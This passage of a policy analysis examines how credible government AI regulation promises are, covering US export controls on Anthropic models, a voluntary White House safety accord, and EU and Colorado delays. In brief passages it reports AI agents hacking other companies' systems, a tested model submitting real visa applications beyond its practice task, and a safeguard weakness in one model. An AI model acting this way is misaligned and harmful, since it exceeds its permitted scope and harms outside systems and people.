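Lutnick presented the outcome as a success for cooperation. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that officials had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He had some reason to be satisfied, because within 18 days the government had obtained a stronger safeguard and promises about future models, and the product was back on sale. Anthropic also called the talks productive, although it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason not to prolong the dispute. Lutnick's use of "approve" is striking because the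 government had disclaimed any preclearance requirement four weeks earlier.

### What the disclaimer left open

Commerce did not violate the order of 2 June. Section 3(c) only bars agencies from interpreting the voluntary framework in section 3 as authority for a compulsory licence. They can still require licences under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves their powers under those laws. Section 5 also bars enforcement of the order in court. These provisions are standard in executive orders, so they are not evidence of a plan to use export controls.

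A careful lawyer could have spotted the gap on 2 June, but few would have guessed how the government would use it. BIS had never applied export controls to the use of an AI model, and its published advice suggested that it would not. A developer that relied on the fact sheet or on Sacks would have thought the promise was much broader than the one Trump had signed. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), a Bloomberg analysis, read the promise broadly and concluded that the administration had moved to do exactly what it had disclaimed.

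The government could answer that an export licence governs who may receive a product abroad, not whether a company may release it. A machine tool manufacturer can sell at home while it waits for a licence to ship overseas, but the distinction matters much less for an online service whose operator cannot tell foreigners from Americans. Officials also did not keep to the distinction with GPT-5.6, where they restricted American customers as well.

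Trump could have made a narrower but firmer promise. For example, he could have told Commerce to give written reasons before using export law to restrict access to a model, or to wait until the National Security Agency had found that it was a covered model. Lutnick would have had to follow such an instruction unless a later order removed it.

Developers can normally escape hold-up by selling access abroad. The letter also took this option away from Anthropic, because Lutnick's licence requirement applied to the models everywhere.

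The direct loss was probably modest. If a leading model earns its revenue evenly over about six months, 18 days offline cost a tenth of that revenue. In the earlier data centre example, the project's value would fall from 100 to 90, still far above the 60 it cost to build. But on 12 June nobody outside the government knew how long the controls would last. A developer that feared a permanent shutdown just after launch, which would leave it with nothing, would build only if it put the chance of such a shutdown at 40% or less.

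### Objections from the industry

Anthropic complained that Commerce had followed no process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but it did not object to the government having the power to stop a release. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the controls ended, the company asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

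Paul Lekas, head of public policy at the Software & Information Industry Association, also saw a "real need for a formal process" in place of one-off licences, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The association is a trade group whose members include leading AI companies. An adviser who works with major laboratories said they were "walking on eggshells", because a company that pressed the White House for answers might become the next target of export controls. That fear makes the policy harder to correct, since officials hear less from the firms that know most about its effects.

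The harshest critic was Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on emerging technology. He argued that officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had not prepared for them or hired the experts they needed. He said they were now overreacting to predictable problems with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He considered this far more damaging than Biden's policies, and said it had produced "an almost complete moratorium on new releases".

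The moratorium was narrower and shorter than that. It affected a few of the most capable models, and most of it was over within two weeks of Khan's remarks. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic also launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the controls ended. Khan's point about preparation is better supported. When Lutnick signed his letter, the agencies still had 50 days to produce their benchmarks and framework, so the government had no agreed measure of how serious a weakness was and no milder remedy ready. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, likewise attributes the government's use of blunt tools to the lack of a standard evaluation process and proportionate remedies.

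### Why the promise gave way

The president had not changed, and the June order still described heavy regulation as a threat to innovation. But the government probably never had a single set of aims. Officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and how mandatory the vetting should be. Platformer described one group working to remove Anthropic's models from federal agencies while another tried to expand their use. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that by mid-June Sacks was stepping back from daily involvement and Lutnick was gaining influence. The clause Sacks praised and the letter Lutnick signed came from different sides of this argument.

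The report of a weakness in Fable 5 was only partly a surprise. Anthropic had said when it released the model that perfect protection was probably impossible, so a well-informed official could have predicted on 2 June that somebody would find a way around the safeguards, but not how serious it would be. If the weakness exposed the full abilities of Mythos 5, or if a Chinese group had gained access, the government learned something that justified a change of course. The evidence that would settle whether either happened is not public.

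Officials restricted GPT-5.6, however, because of its general level of capability, without any report that its safeguards had failed. The order of 2 June was written in anticipation of more models like Mythos, so new information cannot explain the restriction.

Time inconsistency fits this case less well than the dates suggest, because the promise does not seem to have changed Anthropic's behavior. The company released Fable 5 a week after the order, but it had spent the month before the launch moving staff onto the model's safeguards, so it probably would have released the model anyway. There is also little sign that the administration as a whole wanted to bind itself. Sacks apparently did, but the order Trump signed left every department's existing powers intact.

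Disagreement inside the government best explains why the promise sounded broad but bound almost nobody, and the reported weakness gave officials who favoured firmer control a chance to act. The theory of time inconsistency applies more directly to the voluntary testing that followed, which resembles the earlier disclosure example. The government wanted developers to show it their models early and promised not to turn this into a licensing system. But after June, developers knew that if they showed the government a dangerous model, it could restrict that model by letter.

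## United States, July to December 2026: an unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

Commerce withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and the Trump administration finished the voluntary testing framework promised in the June order by its deadline a month later. The administration got six companies to sign a safety accord in September and to accept dates in December. No public report appears to describe a second use of export controls against a particular model. The government was probably somewhat easier to predict by then than in June, when it set policy by private letter. But developers could learn almost nothing from the government's public documents about what would trigger the next restriction.

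### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House had classified both the benchmarks and the thresholds that determine which models the framework covers. It had not classified the framework itself, but did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House would not disclose who had seen the final text or when companies would start using it. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed that the White House would discuss the framework with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents. The White House does not appear to have published the text since.

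Secrecy weakens a promise because people can punish only the breaches they notice. The data centre example gives an idea of how much this matters. Take a government with a discount factor of 0.75. If it breaks a promise of light rules, it gains 25 at once. If investors then leave for good, it loses 10 in every later period, which is worth 10 × 0.75/(1 − 0.75) = 30 today, so it keeps the promise. Now suppose investors notice a breach only with probability d. The expected loss falls to 30d, and the government keeps the promise only if

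30d ≥ 25, so d ≥ 83%, approximately.

A promise of moderate rules is much less fragile than a promise of light ones. Breaking it gains the government 7 and risks a loss worth 84, so the government keeps it even if investors would notice only one breach in twelve. The United States has promised light rules, and that promise holds only if investors would notice nearly every breach.

The companies that read the draft can probably tell whether officials are following the framework, but after June they have reason not to complain in public. Other developers, investors and customers cannot tell. If officials asked a company to delay a release, these outsiders would not know whether the framework allowed the request. They also cannot check whether the agencies are letting dangerous models through.

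There is a good security argument for hiding the tests. A published benchmark would show foreign intelligence services which cyber abilities worry the US government most, and perhaps which ones it cannot measure. Developers could train a model on the published tasks until its score meant little, or keep its score just below a published threshold.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for procedure, such as which official decides, how long a review may last and whether the company receives written reasons. Tax authorities publish the tax code but keep secret how they choose which returns to audit, and the White House could divide its framework in the same way. Publication would make each revision awkward, and officials might object because they expect to revise a first version often. But that awkwardness would also give companies some reason to believe the text.

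### The accord of 29 September

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump met the heads of the leading companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI.

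The accord has four points, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, outlines. Each company undertakes to have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
- staff with enough authority to oversee those controls;
- assessments by independent outsiders;
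- an independent committee of its board to review progress.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business. Duball calls the last of these xAI, as do Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In December the White House instead named SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had taken over xAI earlier in the year. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

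Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside him, described the commitments as "voluntary on behalf of the industry", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Nobody announced a penalty for breaking the commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

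Trump said the companies would comply because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong and because they would be "policing each other". The first reason is reasonable. Duball reports that OpenAI already faced a class action over a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic had warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The accord might also help a plaintiff, who could point to a standard the company had publicly accepted.

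The second half is doubtful, because a developer can't see whether a rival's internal controls work. As in the model by Han and colleagues, pledges have little effect unless others can detect and punish a breach. The accord calls for a pledge but sets no penalty for breaking it, and it leaves detection to auditors whom the companies hire.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six companies and agreed the timetable below, which the White House published on X that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

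| What each company agreed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a dated roadmap for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum company standards for these controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Have independent board members review compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

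Dates make a promise easier to test. Before 3 December, a company that had done nothing could say it was still working on the accord. From 1 January, it will be either on time or late. However, companies have to announce only the roadmap, so outsiders will learn about the team, the auditor and the standards only if the company or the White House tells them.

The later deadlines are also less firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, agree on a two-year review and still meet the timetable.

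The companies also choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or leave the most serious risks out of the assessment, and still claim to have met the same commitment as a stricter rival. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and so would probably gain from the minimum qualifications Desai recommends.

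The criticism is still sound. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law decides who may do that work and holds them liable for doing it badly. An AI auditor under the accord answers mainly to its client. It may lose the contract if it reports a serious fault, and the accord provides no official to whom it can take a disputed finding.

### What the government undertook not to do

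The accord's four points commit the companies but not the government, a distinction that matters to developers. The accord looks like an exchange of promises because the president signed it along with the companies, and Trump encouraged this reading by calling it "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection". However, none of the published accounts describes a promise by the government to refrain from licensing, export controls or requests to hold back a model. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord leaves scope for future federal legislation. The signatories seem to have understood this, since Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

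The clearest public statement of restraint is still the disclaimer in the June order. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) took it to mean that the government had no authority to approve or block launches, but a week later the letter to Anthropic showed how little the disclaimer covered. The August framework may contain a firmer commitment, such as a limit on what officials can do with the models they test. Because the framework is unpublished, such a commitment would reassure only the companies that have read it.

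Within two weeks of the accord, the government was asking for more. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

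The next day, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had just created to lead AI policy, responded that reporting and repairing such incidents was a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Its statement included no penalties. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the statement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

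The task force's leaders also warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Yet *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. It asked one of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, to build a reporting system. A day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

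The October demand did not break the accord, which had promised nothing about reporting. New information also does little to explain the demand. The visa applications were new, but officials had known before 29 September that models were breaking into outside systems, and they could have added prompt reporting to the accord as a fifth point. The administration's stated aim was still self-regulation, and nothing suggests that it wanted to limit its own discretion, which it used in making the demand. A developer has to guess whether an "obligation" without a legal basis or a penalty is a real duty, and after June the safest guess is that ignoring it could harm the company.

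Some evidence, however, suggests that companies can decline the government's requests. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after the companies found weaknesses in existing methods. Their joint statement of 5 December announced no pause, although it said that they had restricted access to the findings. Two days earlier, officials and the companies had said that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. If the government accepts this partial refusal without retaliating, its requests will look more voluntary than they did in June, but it is too early to tell whether it will.

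The government has also begun to offer restraint on one narrow subject, the reporting of cyber threats. In November, the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report cyber vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On 8 December, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reported a presidential memo that gives agencies 12 months to encourage such reports and eases companies' liability.

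This relief resembles the waived fine in the earlier disclosure example, but the task force had in mind companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. It is unclear whether the relief would protect a developer whose own model caused the harm, and that developer has the most to fear from reporting.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. They cannot easily replace Trump's voluntary policy with a statute, because he could veto any bill they passed, and Duball reports that he still opposes federal legislation. Trump also has a political reason to hold out, since AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with him. Voluntary rules could therefore last until his term ends on 20 January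 2029.

The new majority can still change what companies should expect. It can attach AI duties to a budget or defence bill that Trump wants to sign. Its committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, as WilmerHale expects them to, and could demand the August framework. If they obtained it, more people could tell when officials departed from it. A federal ban on state AI laws is probably less likely now, at least without strict federal duties to replace them.

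The task force will choose its approach before most of this can happen, because its 120 days run out around 12 February 2027. It may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body might outlast the administration more easily than a presidential accord, because the companies would own it, but a later government could still impose its own duties on them.

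Suppose a developer puts the chance of strict federal duties at 20% in each of Trump's last two years, and at 50% under the next president if they have not arrived by then. The chance that it will face them at some point is

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 68%.

These figures are only illustrative. In the earlier examples, a firm at 68% would still build a data centre, because its limit was 80%, and would also prepare early for a strict safety rule, because that became worthwhile above 62.5%. So a developer could sensibly invest as though the light touch would last while also preparing for it to end. But the firm in the preparation example knew what the rule would require, and American developers in December 2026 do not. That is a reason to spend on security and testing that would be useful under any law, rather than on paperwork for a law that nobody has written.

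## European Union and Colorado: duties enacted, then postponed

Unlike India's ministry and the American presidents, who made promises they could withdraw without a vote, the European Union and Colorado put theirs into statutes. In 2024 both enacted strict duties that would begin much later, so that companies had time to prepare. Both then postponed the most demanding duties before they took effect, and Colorado later replaced them with lighter ones.

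### The timetable of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in an area such as hiring, education, credit or policing, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that the system complies with the Act before selling it. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

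The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed some of the dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers last updated in October 2026, covers most of the dates below.

| Duty or power | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
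|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
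| High-risk systems, by use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. For the first year, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not fine developers for breaching these duties.

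### From "no pause" to a proposed delay

The high-risk duties are general, so companies were waiting for technical standards that would spell them out. A system built to these standards is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and also missed the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025.

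By the summer of 2025, firms therefore had grounds to expect a delay. In April the EU had postponed some of its rules on corporate sustainability reporting, a measure it called "stop the clock". In June Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, told national ministers that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the AI Act if the standards were not ready. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and those for general-purpose models.

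The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." He pointed out that the deadlines were in a legal text.

This was accurate, since the Commission cannot change a date in an EU regulation by itself. But it can propose a change to the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. In November 2025, four and a half months after Regnier spoke, it proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to "the availability of standards or other support tools". The duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that these were available, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028.

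A start date that depends on a stated condition can still be a rule in Kydland and Prescott's sense, but the Commission would have judged whether its own condition had been met. Employees of AI companies also sit on the standards committees, and slow work by the committees would have postponed their employers' duties. The Parliament and Council dropped the condition and made the two latest possible start dates the fixed ones. Firms can plan around a fixed date more easily, although the duties will now not begin until December 2027 even if the standards are ready well before then.

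### What the EU adopted in 2026

Negotiators for the Parliament and Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Two parliamentary committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The new regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a client notice from the law firm Garrigues, describes this as "the very last minute".

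For some systems, the postponement amounts to a permanent exemption. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first sale under the original timetable, but now it may never have to. The Omnibus also clarifies that one unit sold before the duties begin exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

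A company can therefore avoid the cost of preparation by launching early, even though the long lead time was meant to encourage companies to prepare. How much this matters depends on what regulators count as a significant change. Developers revise AI products often, so many of these exemptions may be short.

The Omnibus softened some duties as well as delaying them. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to take measures that support it. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component and gave national governments another year to set up the "sandboxes" in which companies can test AI under supervision.

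In other respects the law became stricter. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new bans and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, impose fines and add daily penalties until a company complies. The National Law Review (2026) warned companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause.

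That warning applies most strongly to frontier developers. The EU did not delay their duties, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How it will use this power is less clear. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the agenda for the European AI Board's 17 September meeting, which includes enforcement priorities and recent incidents, to the operating plan of a regulator with a caseload. But an agenda is weak evidence of how the Commission will enforce the rules, and developers will learn more from its first investigation.

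### The Code of Practice

General-purpose models had no official standards either. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any, according to the European Parliament. It instead used a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the most capable models.

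OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the AI Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way. Mistral had asked for a pause only days before it agreed to sign, so a company that lobbies for delay may still be prepared to comply.

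The code gives its signatories less protection than a standard would. They can rely on it to show how they comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they do. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a binding legal act, on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect". Signatories therefore have good reason to expect lenient treatment but no guarantee of it.

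### The official reasons

In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. Standards and guidance were late, and so was the work of setting up the national authorities that would supervise high-risk systems. It argues that keeping the original date would have jeopardised the duties and greatly increased the cost of meeting them.

These problems were real. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The Commission also missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that these were still drafts when the Omnibus appeared in July.

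But compliance is possible without a standard. The duties for general-purpose models began on time, with a code in place of standards. A code would have been much harder to arrange for high-risk systems. Few developers make general-purpose models, and the Commission supervises them itself, while high-risk systems come from a great many companies, some of them small, in fields from education to policing. Some of these systems also need assessment by an outside body, and governments were late in setting up the arrangements for approving those bodies. The official explanation therefore has some force, but it leaves open why the Commission did not publish more guidance of its own while the standards were late.

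The third reason, competitiveness, better explains why the Omnibus narrowed definitions and softened the duty to train staff, since lateness alone would have required only new dates. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from the Council, presents the law as part of a series of ten "omnibus" packages since February 2025, on subjects including farming, defence and cars. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, describes the changes as supporting companies while maintaining the Act's "main provisions and risk-based approach".

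Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to time inconsistency. The EU clearly wanted to bind itself in 2024, because it wrote exact dates into a regulation that only another regulation could change. It later learned little that it could not have foreseen. The standards bodies had already missed their first deadline when Regnier ruled out a pause, and a well-informed official could have predicted in 2024 that some of the 27 governments would be late. However, the ten packages suggest that the EU's aims had changed, at least in part. It probably postponed the duties both because its view of regulation had changed and because enforcing them would have been awkward when hardly anyone was ready.

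### Did firms wait because they expected a delay?

The European Commission's main evidence of unreadiness was about public authorities and standards bodies, and the standards were late before most firms had much reason to expect a postponement. The European case therefore began differently from the earlier model of self-fulfilling delay, in which unready firms cause the postponement.

Public bodies may still have moved more slowly because they expected a postponement. A national government that expects the date to be pushed back has little reason to hurry a law through parliament to create a supervisor. The Act set deadlines for governments and the Commission, but only companies faced fines under it. The Commission can take a government to court for missing a deadline, but this is slow, and the Commission was in a poor position to do so while missing its own deadlines.

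The model fits the months after November 2025 much better. Suppose a firm thought in December that the Omnibus had a 70% chance of passing in time. That left a 30% chance that the duties would begin in August 2026, far below the earlier example's threshold of 62.5%, so it made sense to stop preparing. Each firm that stopped made it harder for the Parliament to reject the proposal, because rejection would have imposed the duties on companies that had believed the Commission. By June 2026, a vote for delay protected those companies, but it also rewarded firms that had distrusted the earlier announcement.

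This is an inference from incentives. Measuring the effect would require a survey that asked the same firms how ready they were and when they expected the duties to begin, and nobody seems to have published one. The committee vote of 93 to 4 is consistent with the idea that few politicians still saw the original date as a serious option.

### Those who wanted a delay and those who did not

The companies that wrote in July 2025 asked for a two-year delay. They received 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 for regulated products, with no pause for general-purpose models. They had argued that companies could not reasonably prepare for rules whose details were missing. That argument was fair for the high-risk duties but weaker for general-purpose models, since the code appeared a week after they wrote and most of the leading developers signed it.

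A company that prepared on time lost some money, but much less than one that prepared for the American diffusion rule. The EU postponed most of the high-risk duties without repealing them, so most of the work will still be useful. If a company spent 10 on preparation 16 months too early, and could have earned 10% a year on the money, it lost about 1.4 in returns. It would also have paid staff to keep its records up to date. Garrigues adds that many organisations will have to revisit their compliance plans because the content of the rules changed too.

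Early preparers' loss relative to their competitors may matter more. The Omnibus gave late starters another 16 months, so in the earlier example they would pay the ordinary cost of 10 instead of the rushed cost of 16. Early preparation brought no competitive advantage, and managers who argued for it will find it harder to persuade their firms next time.

Civil society groups opposed the delay. In November 2025 more than 100 of them signed an open letter against the Commission's wider digital package, which also proposed changes to data protection law. They called the package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. That description is hard to apply to the AI part alone, which kept the bans and the duties for general-purpose AI and later gained new bans. But the groups had a sound point about whom the delay would harm, since a person rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027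 will lack the protections that the Act had promised from August 2026.

The changes did not satisfy some critics of the AI Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act regulates too much and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. On this view, the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. If that is right, the pressure to weaken the duties will return as December 2027 approaches.

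### Colorado's law

In May 2024, Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad US state law on high-risk AI. It covered systems that help make important decisions about people in fields such as employment, housing and lending. The law required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintended differences in how a system treated people of different races or sexes. It also required businesses using these systems to assess their effects and run a programme to manage the risks.

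The duties were to begin on 1 February 2026. The governor, Jared Polis, expressed reservations when he signed the bill and asked the legislature to improve it before then. Lawmakers convened several task forces, according to the legislative staff summary *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026). They had not agreed on a revision by August 2025, when a special session moved the start to 30 June 2026.

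On 9 April 2026 xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI law as unconstitutional. The federal government moved to join the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened in a suit against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

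Lawyers' advice from these weeks illustrates the option value of waiting. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) told employers to prepare as though the law would begin on 30 June, but to watch for developments that might make this unnecessary. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* added that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was already sceptical of the law and might choose not to enforce it. An employer who read both would probably have put the chance of enforcement well below 62.5%.

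Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first version had been "pretty aggressive".

The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. A business must tell people when it uses automated technology in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the technology's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review where "commercially reasonable". Developers must give their business customers the information they need to comply. Holland & Knight (2026) also note special provisions for health care, insurers and lenders.

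Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an additional employee. A company could reasonably conclude that inspections will be rare, even though the attorney general's existing staff can help and the duties will apply for only half of that budget year.

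Federal pressure explains only part of this retreat. Colorado first postponed the law more than three months before Trump's executive order against state AI laws and seven months before xAI sued. State officials had disagreed about the law since the day Polis signed it. The legislature probably wanted to bind companies in 2024, but the governor's request for changes made it clear that the text was provisional. The lawsuit and the court order then gave lawmakers who already wanted a narrower law a strong reason to finish one.

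### A promise of leniency

Colorado now has the opposite problem, because companies want to know whether they can trust the state to be lenient. The replacement law requires Weiser to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the main duties begin. He published an interim draft on 6 October. Businesses complained about the tight schedule, and his office replied that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted.

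In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a statement of lenient enforcement policy "does not bind future enforcement decisions" and does not define the violations it mentions. The Chamber wants either the duties under the rules to begin at least 12 months after the final rules appear, or the lenient policy to be written into the rules.

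The Chamber has an interest in delay, but its point about credibility is correct. Term limits oblige Weiser to leave office in January 2027, within weeks of the law taking effect, and the cover letter will not bind his successor. The 60-day correction period is a firmer promise because it is in the statute, although the attorney general decides whether a violation can be corrected. In October, by contrast, three consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, urged Weiser to make the rules stronger.

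### What the statutes protected

Both legislatures could change the duties only by publicly passing another law, and if they had done nothing, the duties would have begun. By contrast, the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the diffusion rule with a press release. In Europe, the need for a new law forced the Parliament and Council to agree on exact dates, and any duty they did not agree to change stayed as it was. This protected the general-purpose duties most. They were already in force when the Commission made its proposal, and developers had spent money on compliance, so a delay would have brought those developers much less relief.

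In both places, the duties that had not yet begun were the easiest to postpone because few people had experienced their benefits, while companies could describe their costs in detail. A long lead time gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives opponents time to organise. Unlike Colorado, the EU kept most of the content of its high-risk duties, so a European firm that prepared early has mostly lost time. A Colorado business that wrote impact assessments for the 2024 law prepared for duties that no longer exist, although what it learned about its systems may help it answer discrimination claims.

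Enforcing either statute depended on further work that the statute could not guarantee. The AI Act could not make standards committees finish their standards, and Colorado's legislature has again set a start date that may arrive at almost the same time as the detailed rules. A state statute is also more vulnerable to challenge in federal court than an executive's promise of light regulation, because companies rarely sue to demand more regulation.

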